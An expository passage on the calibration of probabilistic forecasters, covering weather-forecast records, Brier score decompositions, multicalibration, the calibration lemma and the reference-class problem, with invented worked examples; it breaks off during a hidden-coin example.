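# Conditional calibration of probabilistic forecasters: how frequencies give subjective probabilities their meaning and reach

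## Forecasts, frequencies and the basic idea of calibration

Calibration is a standard for judging probabilistic forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% forecast, about 70% of the days given a 70% forecast, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. Conditional calibration requires the same agreement within chosen subsets of cases, such as winter days or days that began with a particular barometer reading. Meteorologists and psychologists have long used calibration to check human judgement, and machine-learning developers use it to check their models.

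Such a standard is needed because a single outcome shows almost nothing about whether a probability was right, though a long run of outcomes can show a good deal. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, rain would not prove the forecast right, since it would also be consistent with a forecast of 60% or 95%, and a dry day would not prove it wrong, since the forecast allowed for one. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) give an extreme example in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research. A person who assigns .7 to a statement that turns out false has not necessarily made a mistake, but if the same person assigns .7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 of them are true, something is wrong with the assessments.

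### Beliefs checked by counting

From here on, a forecaster is any rule that takes an input (what is known about a case) and returns a number between 0 and 1. The rule may be a meteorologist's judgment or a trained model. The outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and the relative frequency of the event in a set of cases is the share of cases with outcome 1.

People read the forecaster's number in two ways. On the subjective reading, 70% expresses a degree of belief. Lichtenstein and colleagues, following the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, hold that there is no "correct" probability in the world to compare it with. On the frequency reading, 70% is a fact about a set of cases, such as the share of wet days among days of a certain kind. A frequency is easy to check but hard to apply to a single day such as tomorrow, while a degree of belief applies easily to tomorrow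 but is hard to check.

Calibration treats a forecast probability as a belief and checks it by counting how often the forecast event happens. The statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), recommends this partly because it requires only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the "true" probability of rain on a given day. An earlier proposal defined that true probability as the long-run frequency of rain among days identical in all relevant respects. Dawid doubts that anyone could identify such days, or that two forecasters would agree on them (the problem of reference classes, which has its own section).

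Here is an invented record of 200 days.

| Forecast of rain | Days with this forecast | Days on which it rained | Relative frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% |

A plot of the last column against the first is the forecaster's calibration curve, and for a calibrated forecaster it runs along the diagonal. Real records never match this neatly. If rain fell independently with a chance of 30% on each of 40 days, the number of wet days would vary from 7 to 17 in more than 90% of such periods, so a small sample can make a poor forecaster look calibrated or a good one look miscalibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who answers .2 where .35 would be right and .8 where .7 would be right. On a test of 100 questions, this person can have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated.

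The events in a row need not be alike. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) observe that researchers had used the subjective view of probability to justify pooling forecasts of quite diverse events and statements. If 70% is a degree of belief, then a 70% for rain and a 70% for a statement about the length of a canal can go into the same row. The row's frequency describes the person who made the judgements, and may not describe rain or canals very well. The next section, on the formal kinds of calibration, covers how finely to divide the cases.

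### Weather forecasters and quiz-takers

The first large bodies of evidence came from weather forecasting, because forecasters give probabilities daily and learn the outcome within hours. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had graded by confidence. Of the predictions he marked "almost certain", 98.5% came true, compared with 78.7% of those he marked "doubtful". In 1951 eight forecasters in Salt Lake City went further and attached probabilities to 1,095 rain forecasts, but these probabilities were too high over most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues, who describe both studies, suspect that the forecasters were hedging, since the public minds unexpected rain more than a false warning of it.

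Results improved once probabilities became routine. The US Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, began a nationwide programme of rain probabilities in 1965. Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce a quarter of the data that the Bureau collected between April 1967 and March 1968, with each curve based on more than 16,800 forecasts. Stated probability and observed frequency differed by .03 on average for the period immediately after the forecast, and by .05 for the most distant of the three periods. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, drew on operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that weather forecasters can give such probabilities reliably ("reliability" is the meteorologists' word for calibration). Forecasters might consult a computer's output, but the probabilities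 they published were their own subjective judgements. For temperature, they could give a probability for an interval, such as a 75% probability that the day's maximum in Denver would lie between 63 and 67°F.

How well calibrated forecasters appear depends on what counts as rain. In one year of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether the forecasters meant to include traces of less than a hundredth of an inch. Their six-hour forecasts were too high if traces did not count, and their twelve-hour forecasts were too low if traces did. In the other two cases, their forecasts were very well calibrated.

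Later, much larger checks found worse calibration in some cases. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, collected almost 13 million rain forecasts from the National Weather Service and two private companies, for 734 stations over two years. Most of the Weather Service's warm-season probabilities failed their test of calibration at the 99% level. With this much data, even a small departure is enough to fail. For 10,000 forecasts of 30%, the limit is little more than one percentage point. The test also treats the forecasts as independent, which Bickel and colleagues acknowledge they are not, and accounting for the dependence would allow larger departures. Some of the errors were still large. Three-day forecasts in the warm season averaged 15.8%, while it rained 21.9% of the time.

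The Weather Channel, a private provider, did worse at low probabilities. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, followed its forecasts at 42 American locations for 14 months. Its near-term probabilities between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but after a same-day forecast of 20%, which it issued 4,930 times, rain followed only 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim trace part of the problem to the forecasting procedure, in which human forecasters changed the verbal description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the probability.

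Ordinary people answering quiz questions are much less well calibrated than weather forecasters. In the usual laboratory task, a person picks one of two answers (which magazine had the larger circulation in 1970, *Playboy* or *Time*?) and states the probability, from .5 upwards, that the choice is correct. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* reports the typical result for questions of moderate difficulty, which is that people are right about 75% of the time when they state .9. Lichtenstein and colleagues found the same overconfidence among American military personnel, employees of a research institute and British undergraduates. Overconfidence depends heavily on difficulty. In one experiment, the least knowledgeable participants were right on 34% of the hardest questions but gave an average probability of .68, while the most knowledgeable were underconfident on the easiest questions.

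Feedback is the obvious explanation for the difference. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who also learn promptly how their judgements turned out, show little or no overconfidence either. A small experiment from 1958 also supports this explanation. Fourteen people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and saw their own calibration curves after each session. By the fifth day their average error in calibration had fallen by 48%, while that of six people without such feedback had risen by 36%. But feedback does not seem to be strictly necessary. Lichtenstein and colleagues report, with open puzzlement, that 150 Israeli students with no training in probability gave nearly calibrated forecasts of the outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia.

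### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster can be calibrated and still be useless. In the invented record it rained on 60 of the 200 days, or 30%. Someone who had announced 30% every morning would have been perfectly calibrated over the whole period without using any information about that day's weather. Dawid notes this weakness. *Safe Probability* (2016), a paper on when a simplified probability model is safe to use, gives the example of a forecaster in the Netherlands who says 50% every day and will be approximately calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that people in calibration training might learn to fall back on the overall rate, which would make their calibration excellent but convey no information.

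The constant forecaster lacks refinement, the separation of cases where the event is likely from cases where it is unlikely. Refinement alone is no better a goal than calibration alone, because a forecaster who says only 0% or 100% makes the sharpest possible distinctions but will generally be miscalibrated. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not.

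The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. Group the N cases by forecast, so that nₖ cases received the forecast pₖ and the event occurred in a share qₖ of them, and let q be the overall frequency. Then

Brier score = q(1 − q) + (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(qₖ − q)²

The term q(1 − q) depends only on how often it rained, so the forecaster cannot change it. The added sum measures miscalibration, the squared gap between each forecast and its frequency. The subtracted sum measures refinement, which grows as the groups' frequencies spread out from the overall rate. The table below applies the formula to the 200 days and adds a forecaster who sorts the days the same way but exaggerates, saying 0% instead of 10% and 90% instead of 70%.

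| Forecaster | q(1 − q) | Miscalibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, as in the record above | 0.210 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.154 |
| Same sorting, exaggerated numbers | 0.210 | 0.013 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| Always 30% | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |

The exaggerating forecaster is miscalibrated but still scores better than the calibrated one who always says 30%. Similarly, the National Weather Service's one-day forecasts in the cool season scored 0.090, where a constant forecast of the overall rate would have scored 0.170. Bickel and colleagues found that refinement contributed about ten times as much to the Service's scores as miscalibration took away, so the failed calibration tests mattered rather little to users. They also found that refinement declined as forecasts reached further ahead, while calibration hardly changed. This is to be expected, because forecasters who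 know less about later days can stay calibrated by keeping their forecasts closer to the overall rate. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, an earlier analysis of the Service's rain forecasts, also judged them relatively well calibrated but somewhat short on refinement.

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, which bears on the umbrella problem in Salt Lake City. Suppose a forecaster believes rain has probability b and reports r. The forecaster then expects a penalty of b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r², which simplifies to (r − b)² + b(1 − b). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when r = b, so reporting b minimizes the expected penalty. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Absolute error is not proper, because someone who believed the probability was 30% would minimize their expected penalty by reporting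 0%.

The best forecasts under a proper scoring rule are calibrated, as *Safe Probability* points out, though a forecaster can be calibrated and still score far worse than the best. The best forecasts must be calibrated because correcting a miscalibrated forecast improves its score. For example, The Weather Channel could have done better on its 4,930 same-day forecasts of 20% without knowing anything more about the weather. If it had announced 5.5%, the observed frequency, each time, its average squared error on them would have been lower by (0.20 − 0.055)², or about 0.02.

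That correction applies to days that are already over. A viewer who sees a new same-day forecast of 20%, and knows the company's record, would be inclined to make the same correction in advance and expect rain with a probability nearer 5%. Dawid mentions a common suggestion that if it has rained on only 20% of the days when a forecaster said 30%, the user should read the next 30% as 20%. This assumes that the next day belongs with the days in the record, and that neither the weather nor the forecaster's habits have changed. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as things people construct with prediction methods, and attributes their usefulness to a form of calibration over finite sets of predictions. Tomorrow's forecast concerns a day outside every completed set, so the question for the following sections is how frequencies among past cases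 can justify a degree of belief about a case nobody has yet seen.

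## What the forecast is conditioned on

A 30% forecast of rain for tomorrow can be compared with several frequencies. One is the frequency of rain on all days that received a 30% forecast. Others are the frequency on only the winter days among them, or on days whose weather readings exactly matched tomorrow's. These frequencies can differ, so a forecaster can be calibrated by one comparison and badly wrong by another.

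### Four conditions

Let X be the input for a case, f(X) the forecast and Y the outcome, which is 1 or 0. E[Y] is the average of Y over all the cases, which is the relative frequency of the event. E[Y | condition] is the same average over only the cases that meet the condition. The cases may form a finite record or a larger population, a difference covered in the next section. Here are four conditions, from weakest to strongest.

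- Equal averages: E[Y] = E[f(X)]. The average forecast equals the overall frequency of the event.
- Calibrated given the output: E[Y | f(X) = p] = p for every forecast p in use. Among the cases that receive forecast p, the event occurs with frequency p. This is the ordinary sense of "calibrated".
- Calibrated on groups: E[Y | f(X) = p, X in G] = p for every forecast p and every group G on a stated list. The same match holds inside each group, for instance among the winter days given 30%.
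- Calibrated at each input: E[Y | X] = f(X). The forecast equals the frequency of the event among all cases with exactly that input.

Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) use all four ideas under other names in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*. They call equal averages "accuracy in expectation", calibration on groups "multicalibration", and a forecaster calibrated at each input the "Bayes optimal predictor".

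An invented climate shows how the conditions differ. It has four equally common kinds of day, defined by the season and whether the barometer is rising or falling in the morning. Overall, it rains on 40% of days.

| Kind of day | Frequency of rain | Constant forecaster | Exaggerating forecaster | Season forecaster | Barometer forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, rising | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
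| Summer, falling | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Winter, rising | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Winter, falling | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A fifth forecaster, the full forecaster, uses both the season and the barometer and announces the frequencies themselves.

The exaggerating forecaster overstates the effect of the season. Its forecasts average 40%, so it satisfies equal averages, but rain falls on 30% of the days it gives a 20% chance and on 50% of the days it gives a 60% chance. The season forecaster announces 30% and 50% instead, so it is calibrated given the output.

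Anyone with a barometer could still find errors in the season forecaster's probabilities. On days with a rising barometer, its forecasts average 0.4, but it rains on only 20% of those days. In both seasons, its forecasts are 0.2 too high on rising days and 0.2 too low on falling days. Each season has equal numbers of rising and falling days, so the errors cancel out when we group days by forecast alone.

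The barometer forecaster does not have this fault. It is calibrated on groups if the listed groups are the rising days and the falling days, but not if the list also includes summer days, because it rains on only 10% of the summer days to which it gives 20%. Only the full forecaster is calibrated on every possible group, because it is calibrated at each input. A later section covers how people choose the groups and build forecasters that are calibrated on them.

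Each condition implies the weaker ones. If a forecaster is calibrated at each input, then within any group, the inputs with forecast p each have frequency p, so their combined frequency is also p. If the list of groups includes the set of all cases, calibration on groups includes calibration given the output. If the frequency matches the forecast at every value of the forecast, the average forecast equals the overall frequency. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, points out that equal averages are therefore a convenient first test. A forecaster that fails it cannot be calibrated given the output, but one that passes may not be calibrated either.

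Multiaccuracy requires only that the average forecast equal the average outcome within each group. Forecasts of 0.15, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.75, in the order of the table, have the right average in summer, in winter, on rising days and on falling days. Yet each is wrong by 0.05, and since no two are equal, this forecaster is not calibrated given the output. The season forecaster is calibrated given the output but has the wrong average on rising days, so neither condition implies the other. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two conditions together have much of the power of multicalibration and require far less computation.

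### Splitting the Brier score

Murphy's three-part formula for the Brier score comes from a simpler split into two parts, which takes only a few lines to derive. Write f for f(X), and let c = E[Y | f(X)] be the frequency of the event among cases that receive the same forecast. The error in each case is the sum of two gaps, one between the outcome and the frequency and one between the frequency and the forecast:

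Y − f = (Y − c) + (c − f)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all cases gives

E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − c)²] + E[(c − f)²] + 2E[(Y − c)(c − f)]

The last term is zero. Among cases with the same forecast, c − f is constant, while Y − c averages zero because c is the average of Y in those cases. The first term on the right also simplifies. Among cases with the same forecast, a share c have outcome 1 and a squared gap of (1 − c)², and the rest have a squared gap of c², so the average is c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c², or c(1 − c). Therefore

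Brier score = E[c(1 − c)] + E[(c − f)²]

The first term, the refinement loss, is the variation in outcomes that remains among cases with the same forecast. The second measures miscalibration. Refinement loss equals the overall variation minus refinement, and substituting this for the first term gives Murphy's formula. The names vary by field. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), what meteorologists called reliability is now often called "calibration loss", and refinement loss has also been called "sharpness" and "resolution".

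| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Exaggerating | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Season | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Barometer | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Full | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

For the exaggerating forecaster, c is 0.3 in summer and 0.5 in winter. Each forecast is off by 0.1, so the miscalibration is 0.1², or 0.01. The refinement loss is the average of 0.3 × 0.7 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.23. These add up to 0.24, which matches the mean of the average squared errors on the four kinds of day (0.10, 0.34, 0.30 and 0.22). The constant forecaster also scores 0.24, all of it from refinement loss.

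*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes the two parts of the Brier score as sorting and labelling. A forecaster sorts days into bins, one for each forecast, and labels each bin with its forecast. Changing every label to the frequency observed in its bin removes the miscalibration and leaves the refinement loss unchanged, so the refinement loss is the lowest Brier score that relabelling can achieve. For example, if it rains every second day, a forecaster who gives 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones has sorted the days perfectly, and its whole score of 1/16 is miscalibration.

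A user can also relabel forecasts as they arrive, by replacing each one with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by as much as relabelling in hindsight would, for any sequence of weather and forecasts. This supports the television viewer who reads The Weather Channel's 20% as something nearer 5%, although the guarantee covers only the average over many days.

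Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that a similar split exists for every proper scoring rule. The choice of rule can still change which forecaster scores better. They construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on another proper rule.

A better score does not guarantee even that the average forecast matches the overall frequency of the event. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* proves this with a construction that also works on the invented climate. Suppose we correct only the season forecaster's forecasts for rising days, which are too high. The new forecasts are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and their Brier score falls from 0.23 to 0.21 because every forecast that changed is now correct. But they average 0.3, while it rains on 40% of days, because the remaining errors are all too low and no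 longer cancel.

Financial forecasts show the same conflict between scores and calibration. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) compares daily forecasts of how much the price of a stock-index future would vary, from 2008 to the start of 2022. A model that used trading data from within each day had an average score of 1.775, against 2.522 for a standard model (lower is better). Yet a statistical test rejected the calibration of the first model and did not reject that of the second. Miscalibration added only 0.034 to the first model's score, while its advantage in refinement over the standard model lowered the score by 0.781. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules based on calibration tests may classify the best forecasts as invalid.

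### The calibration lemma

The season, barometer and full forecasters each divide the days into classes and announce, for each day, the frequency of rain in its class. Every such forecaster is calibrated given the output, by a theorem that van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, calls the calibration lemma.

Divide a set of days into finitely many cells, so that each day belongs to exactly one cell, and let the forecaster announce the frequency of rain in the day's cell. The lemma states that among the days with forecast r, it rains with frequency r. To prove it, collect all the cells in which the frequency of rain is r, and suppose that they contain n₁, n₂, …, nₖ days. The days with forecast r are exactly the days in these cells. The first cell has rn₁ wet days, the second has rn₂, and so on, so the number of wet days is

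rn₁ + rn₂ + … + rnₖ = r(n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Dividing by the total number of days, n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ, gives r.

The cells need not have anything to do with rain. Suppose a forecaster puts summer days with a rising barometer and winter days with a falling one in the same cell, and all other days in a second cell. It rains on 40% of the days in each cell, so the forecaster announces 40% every day. The forecaster is calibrated, but this way of dividing the days discards all the information about rain that the season and the barometer could have provided.

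What the lemma does require is that the frequencies be correct for the very days that the forecaster faces. As van Fraassen notes, someone who knows the right frequencies for days in general can still do badly if those days are an unrepresentative sample. (The lemma is the first step in a larger argument about why degrees of belief should answer to frequencies, which has its own section.)

Conversely, if a forecaster is calibrated given the output, we can group the days into cells by forecast, and the forecast for each cell will equal the frequency in that cell. So a forecaster is calibrated given the output exactly when it announces the true frequencies within some partition of the cases.

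When inputs vary continuously, as temperature and pressure do, a finite list of cells is not enough. Mathematicians then use an information set, which one can think of as all the yes-or-no questions about a case that the forecaster is able to answer. (The formal object is a sigma-algebra.) Call this set I, and suppose the forecaster announces f = E[Y | I], the frequency of the event given all those answers. Then

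E[Y | f] = E[ E[Y | I] | f ] = E[ f | f ] = f

The first equality is the law of iterated expectation. The frequency of rain on all days with a 30% forecast is the average of the frequencies for each possible set of answers that produces it. Each of those frequencies is 30%, so the average is too. This step requires the forecast to be a function of the information in I, which it is. Satopää also states the general converse, that a forecast is calibrated if and only if it equals E[Y | I] for some information set I.

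### Calibrated forecasters who disagree

Since a forecaster can be calibrated on any information set, two calibrated forecasters can disagree about the same day. On a winter day with a rising barometer, the season forecaster gives 50% and the barometer forecaster gives 20%. Both numbers are correct frequencies, one for winter days and one for days with a rising barometer. A forecaster who used both facts would give 30%.

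Averaging the two forecasts does not generally capture everything the forecasters know between them. On winter days with a falling barometer they give 50% and 60%, but it rains on 70% of such days, because the season and the barometer each add a reason to expect rain. In a medical example from Satopää, two calibrated doctors each give a probability of 0.9 that a patient is healthy, one having seen only an MRI scan and the other only a blood test. Someone who saw both results should be more confident than either doctor, but every kind of average of their forecasts is still 0.9. Satopää proves that if calibrated forecasters have different information, a method that always gives a value strictly between their forecasts when those differ will in practice never use all of that information. In the invented climate, the simple average of the two rain forecasts is 0.25, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.55 on the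 four kinds of day. It satisfies equal averages but is too cautious, and it scores 0.2025, slightly worse than the barometer forecaster alone.

Tsyplakov (2015), in *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner*, argues that calibration is ambiguous until one names the information set. This matters because a forecast's examiner often has different information from the forecaster. For example, no outside examiner of the Swedish central bank's inflation forecasts can know everything the bank knew.

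Tsyplakov compares such a forecast with the frequency given both the examiner's information and the forecast itself. Using the examiner's information alone would penalize a forecaster for knowing more. An examiner who knew only the season would expect rain on 30% of summer days, and would fault the full forecaster for giving 10% on some and 50% on others. If the examiner conditions on the forecast as well, the full forecaster passes, because it rains on 10% of the summer days with a forecast of 10%.

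Conditioning on the forecast also reveals errors that averages hide. The forecaster who gave 0.15, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.75 has the right average on rising days and on falling days, so an examiner who compared only those averages would find nothing wrong. But rain fell on only 10% of the rising days with a forecast of 15%. This miscalibrated forecaster still scores 0.1925, which beats the barometer forecaster's 0.20. Tsyplakov also notes that a well-informed forecaster can do better than the best forecast the examiner could have made, even though the examiner can detect the forecaster's miscalibration.

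### How finely to divide the cases

How much miscalibration an evaluator finds depends on how finely the evaluator divides the cases. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, makes this exact by splitting the refinement loss once more. Let h = E[Y | X] be the frequency at each full input, here the season together with the barometer. Then

Brier score = E[h(1 − h)] + E[(h − c)²] + E[(c − f)²]

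The first term is the lowest score anyone could reach with this input. The middle term is the grouping loss, the amount added to the score by giving the same forecast to cases with different frequencies. The last term is miscalibration, as before. The three terms are 0.19, 0.04 and 0 for the season forecaster, and 0.19, 0.04 and 0.01 for the exaggerating forecaster.

The season forecaster has no miscalibration if an evaluator sorts the days by forecast, but a miscalibration of 0.04 if the evaluator sorts them by season and barometer. The Brier score is 0.23 either way, so a finer division only moves part of the score from refinement loss to miscalibration. Tasche is concerned with a common practice in machine learning, in which developers train a model to produce a score and then convert each score to the frequency observed among cases with that score. The conversion can remove the miscalibration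 found when cases are sorted by score, but it doesn't reduce the grouping loss, because it treats all cases with the same score alike.

Grouping forecasts too coarsely can hide miscalibration. If an evaluator put the exaggerating forecaster's 20% days and 60% days into one row, the average forecast and the frequency of rain would both be 40%, and the forecaster would look perfectly calibrated. This is a practical problem with machine-learning models because, as Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022) point out in *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification*, they typically give a different prediction in almost every case. Evaluators then have to pool neighbouring forecasts, since a row with a single case can only have a frequency of 0 or 1.

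*The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that the expected score of the ideal forecast improves as the information set grows, unless the additional information leaves the forecast unchanged. In the example, the best score falls from 0.24 with no information to 0.23 with the season and 0.19 with the season and the barometer. Even calibration at each input is relative to what the input includes. Suppose that half of the summer days with a rising barometer have a west wind and no rain, while the other half have an east wind and rain 20% of the time. The full forecaster's 10% would then be an average over two different kinds of day, just as the season forecaster's 30% was.

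### Auto-calibration

Many forecasts cover more than a single event. A temperature forecast may assign a probability to every possible range of temperatures. Auto-calibration extends calibration given the output to these forecasts. It requires that P(Y in B | F) = F(B) for every set B of possible outcomes, where F is the whole forecast distribution. Among all days with the same forecast distribution for the maximum temperature, the share with a maximum between 20 and 25°C must equal the probability that the distribution gives to that range, and likewise for every other range. The counterpart of the calibration lemma is that a forecast is auto-calibrated exactly when it is the true distribution of outcomes given some information set.

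*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) works out how auto-calibration relates to the many weaker conditions in use. For a yes-or-no event, the forecast is a single number, so auto-calibration is the same as calibration given the output, and several other definitions coincide with it. With three or more outcomes, the definitions differ. Confidence calibration, which is popular in machine learning, checks only the probability given to the outcome the forecaster considers most likely. In an example from the paper, with weather added here, a forecaster gives 40% to a dry day, 30% to rain and 30% to snow every day, while the true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. This forecaster is confidence calibrated because dry days occur 40% of the time, even though rain is the most common outcome and the forecast probability of snow is three times too high.

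Evaluators use weaker conditions because auto-calibration is hard to check when the same distribution rarely occurs twice. Widmann and colleagues propose a test that does not need repeated forecasts. For each case, the evaluator draws a simulated outcome from the forecast distribution. The model is calibrated exactly when the pairs of forecasts and real outcomes have the same joint distribution as the pairs of forecasts and simulated outcomes, so the evaluator can compare the two collections directly. The season forecaster would pass, since simulated rain would be as common as real rain on both its 30% days and its 50% days. If the evaluator added the barometer reading to each pair, the forecaster would fail, because simulated rain would fall on 40% of the days with a rising barometer and real rain on only 20%.

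## Which frequencies count: finite sets, populations and reference classes

Calibration compares forecasts with a frequency, so its meaning depends on which cases are counted. People disagree about this even for weather forecasts. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a survey in which pedestrians in five cities explained what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that three meteorologists in ten expected rain. A woman in Athens said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them. The standard meteorological answer is that rain follows in three out of ten cases when conditions are like today's. This answer doesn't specify which days to count or how similar to today they must be.

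### Counting a finite set

The simplest answer is to name a finite set of cases and count the events in it. Take d cases with forecasts p₁, …, p_d and outcomes y₁, …, y_d. Höltgen, in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls the forecasts calibrated on this set if

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d

In words, the forecasts add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose the forecasts of rain for five days are 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 70%. They add up to 2, so they are calibrated on these days if it rains on exactly two of them, no matter which two. Dividing both sides by d gives the condition of equal averages from the previous section, applied to any set an evaluator chooses. The criterion doesn't require any forecast to be repeated, so it also suits models that almost never issue the same number twice.

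If every forecast in the set is the same number p, the left side is d × p, and the equation becomes

p = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d)/d

The forecast has to equal the relative frequency, as in ordinary calibration, which conditions on the forecaster's output. Finite frequentists use the same equation to define probability as the relative frequency of the event in some actual, finite set of cases. Höltgen uses it as a test that a forecast can pass or fail.

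Defining probability as relative frequency in a finite set causes problems that using frequencies to test forecasts avoids. Alan Hájek (1996), in *“Mises redux” — Redux*, gives fifteen arguments against this definition, known as finite frequentism. It implies that if someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, the coin's probability of heads is 0 or 1, however symmetrical it was. If the coin is tossed 101 times, its probability of heads cannot be exactly 1/2, and if it is never tossed, it has no probability of heads. We normally think a fair coin can have an unlucky run, but a finite frequentist has to say that the run made the coin unfair. In a test, a forecast of 1/2 misses the outcome of a single toss by 1/2, but nobody would hold that against the forecaster.

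The finite-sum criterion does not require the cases to be independent, or the world to contain any probabilities. But someone has to choose the sets, because only a perfect forecaster is calibrated on every set. A single day is also a set, and a forecast is calibrated on it only if it is 0 or 1 and turns out right. The choice also has to come before the outcomes, since anyone who picks out the wet days afterwards will find that the forecasts for them were too low. Höltgen would choose the sets by what the user stands to gain or lose, which the section on decisions takes up. The criterion covers only the cases in the set, so if it holds for last year's forecasts, nothing follows about tomorrow's without some further assumption.

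### Drawing from a population

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually supply that assumption by supposing that the cases come from a population. Each case is a random draw of an input X and an outcome Y from a fixed probability distribution. The frequency in the definition of calibration is then a conditional expectation:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = E[Y | f(X) = p]

If an urn contains one ticket per case, the formula gives a finite frequency, the share of events among the tickets with forecast p. The formula also applies when temperature and pressure vary continuously, or when the population includes next year's hospital patients. A record of past cases is then a sample, and its frequencies are estimates. If chance alone moves a record's frequency away from the forecast, the forecaster fails the finite-sum criterion but is still exactly calibrated in the population.

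All of this assumes that the population exists and stays the same. In *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, Kim (2024) proves under some basic assumptions that a machine can learn the true objective probabilities, if there are any, only if it can observe them directly. Roughly, the machine must be able to calculate them as frequencies in a true population that someone has given it. The data need not be independent, but the machine must assume that they keep coming from the same distribution.

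A pollster who draws names at random from an electoral register has such a population. When nobody draws anything, it is harder to say what the population is. The main objection to this formulation is that the distribution is then part of somebody's model. Dawid finds it remarkable how little statisticians discuss what the probabilities in their models mean. For repeated coin tosses, many would say they are long-run frequencies. But a model of the world's weather might include a correlation between the temperatures in Greenwich and New York at noon on 24 September 2020, a moment that happens only once. One could imagine rerunning the whole history of the Earth's weather many times and taking the average, but Dawid considers this closer to science fiction than to science. Höltgen likewise warns machine-learning researchers against speaking of a "true distribution" outside casinos and other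 tightly controlled settings.

Hypothetical frequentists try to give the distribution a meaning by defining probability as the limit that the relative frequency would approach if the record of cases were infinite. Hájek argues against this view too, in the sequel *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*. One long-standing objection is that any claim about the limit is compatible with any finite set of outcomes. Frequentists can reply that the infinite sequence is an idealization, but Jer Steeger reports a rough consensus among philosophers of probability that this reply does not make frequentism an adequate account of what probabilities are.

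The population formulation is still useful despite these objections. Statisticians can use a model without believing it describes something in the world, as long as the cases behave as the model requires. For calibration, new cases must resemble the recorded ones closely enough for the recorded frequencies to apply to them. But the formulation can also mislead in a simpler way, because a forecaster can be calibrated in the population and badly wrong in nearly every large set of cases that anyone observes.

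### A hidden coin

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. If it landed heads, every later flip comes up heads with probability 2/3, and if it landed tails, with probability 1/3. Given the hidden result, the flips are independent. A forecaster who has to predict all of them beforehand, without seeing the hidden coin, should give each one

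½ × ⅔ + ½ × ⅓ = ½

This forecast equals the conditional expectation, and Paleka and colleagues call the forecaster calibrated. Yet 900 flips will produce either about 600 heads or about 300. In either case, the probability that the count differs from the expected 600 or 300 by more than 50 is below one in a thousand. The forecasts add up to 450, so by the finite-sum criterion they differ from the number of heads by about 150.

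More flips do not help. The squared gap between the frequency of heads and 1/2 has an expected value of

(1/6)² + (2/9)/N

after N flips. The second term comes from the luck of the individual flips and shrinks as N grows. The first comes from the hidden coin, which every flip shares, and it never shrinks. For an ordinary fair coin the expected value is 1/(4N), which does go to zero.

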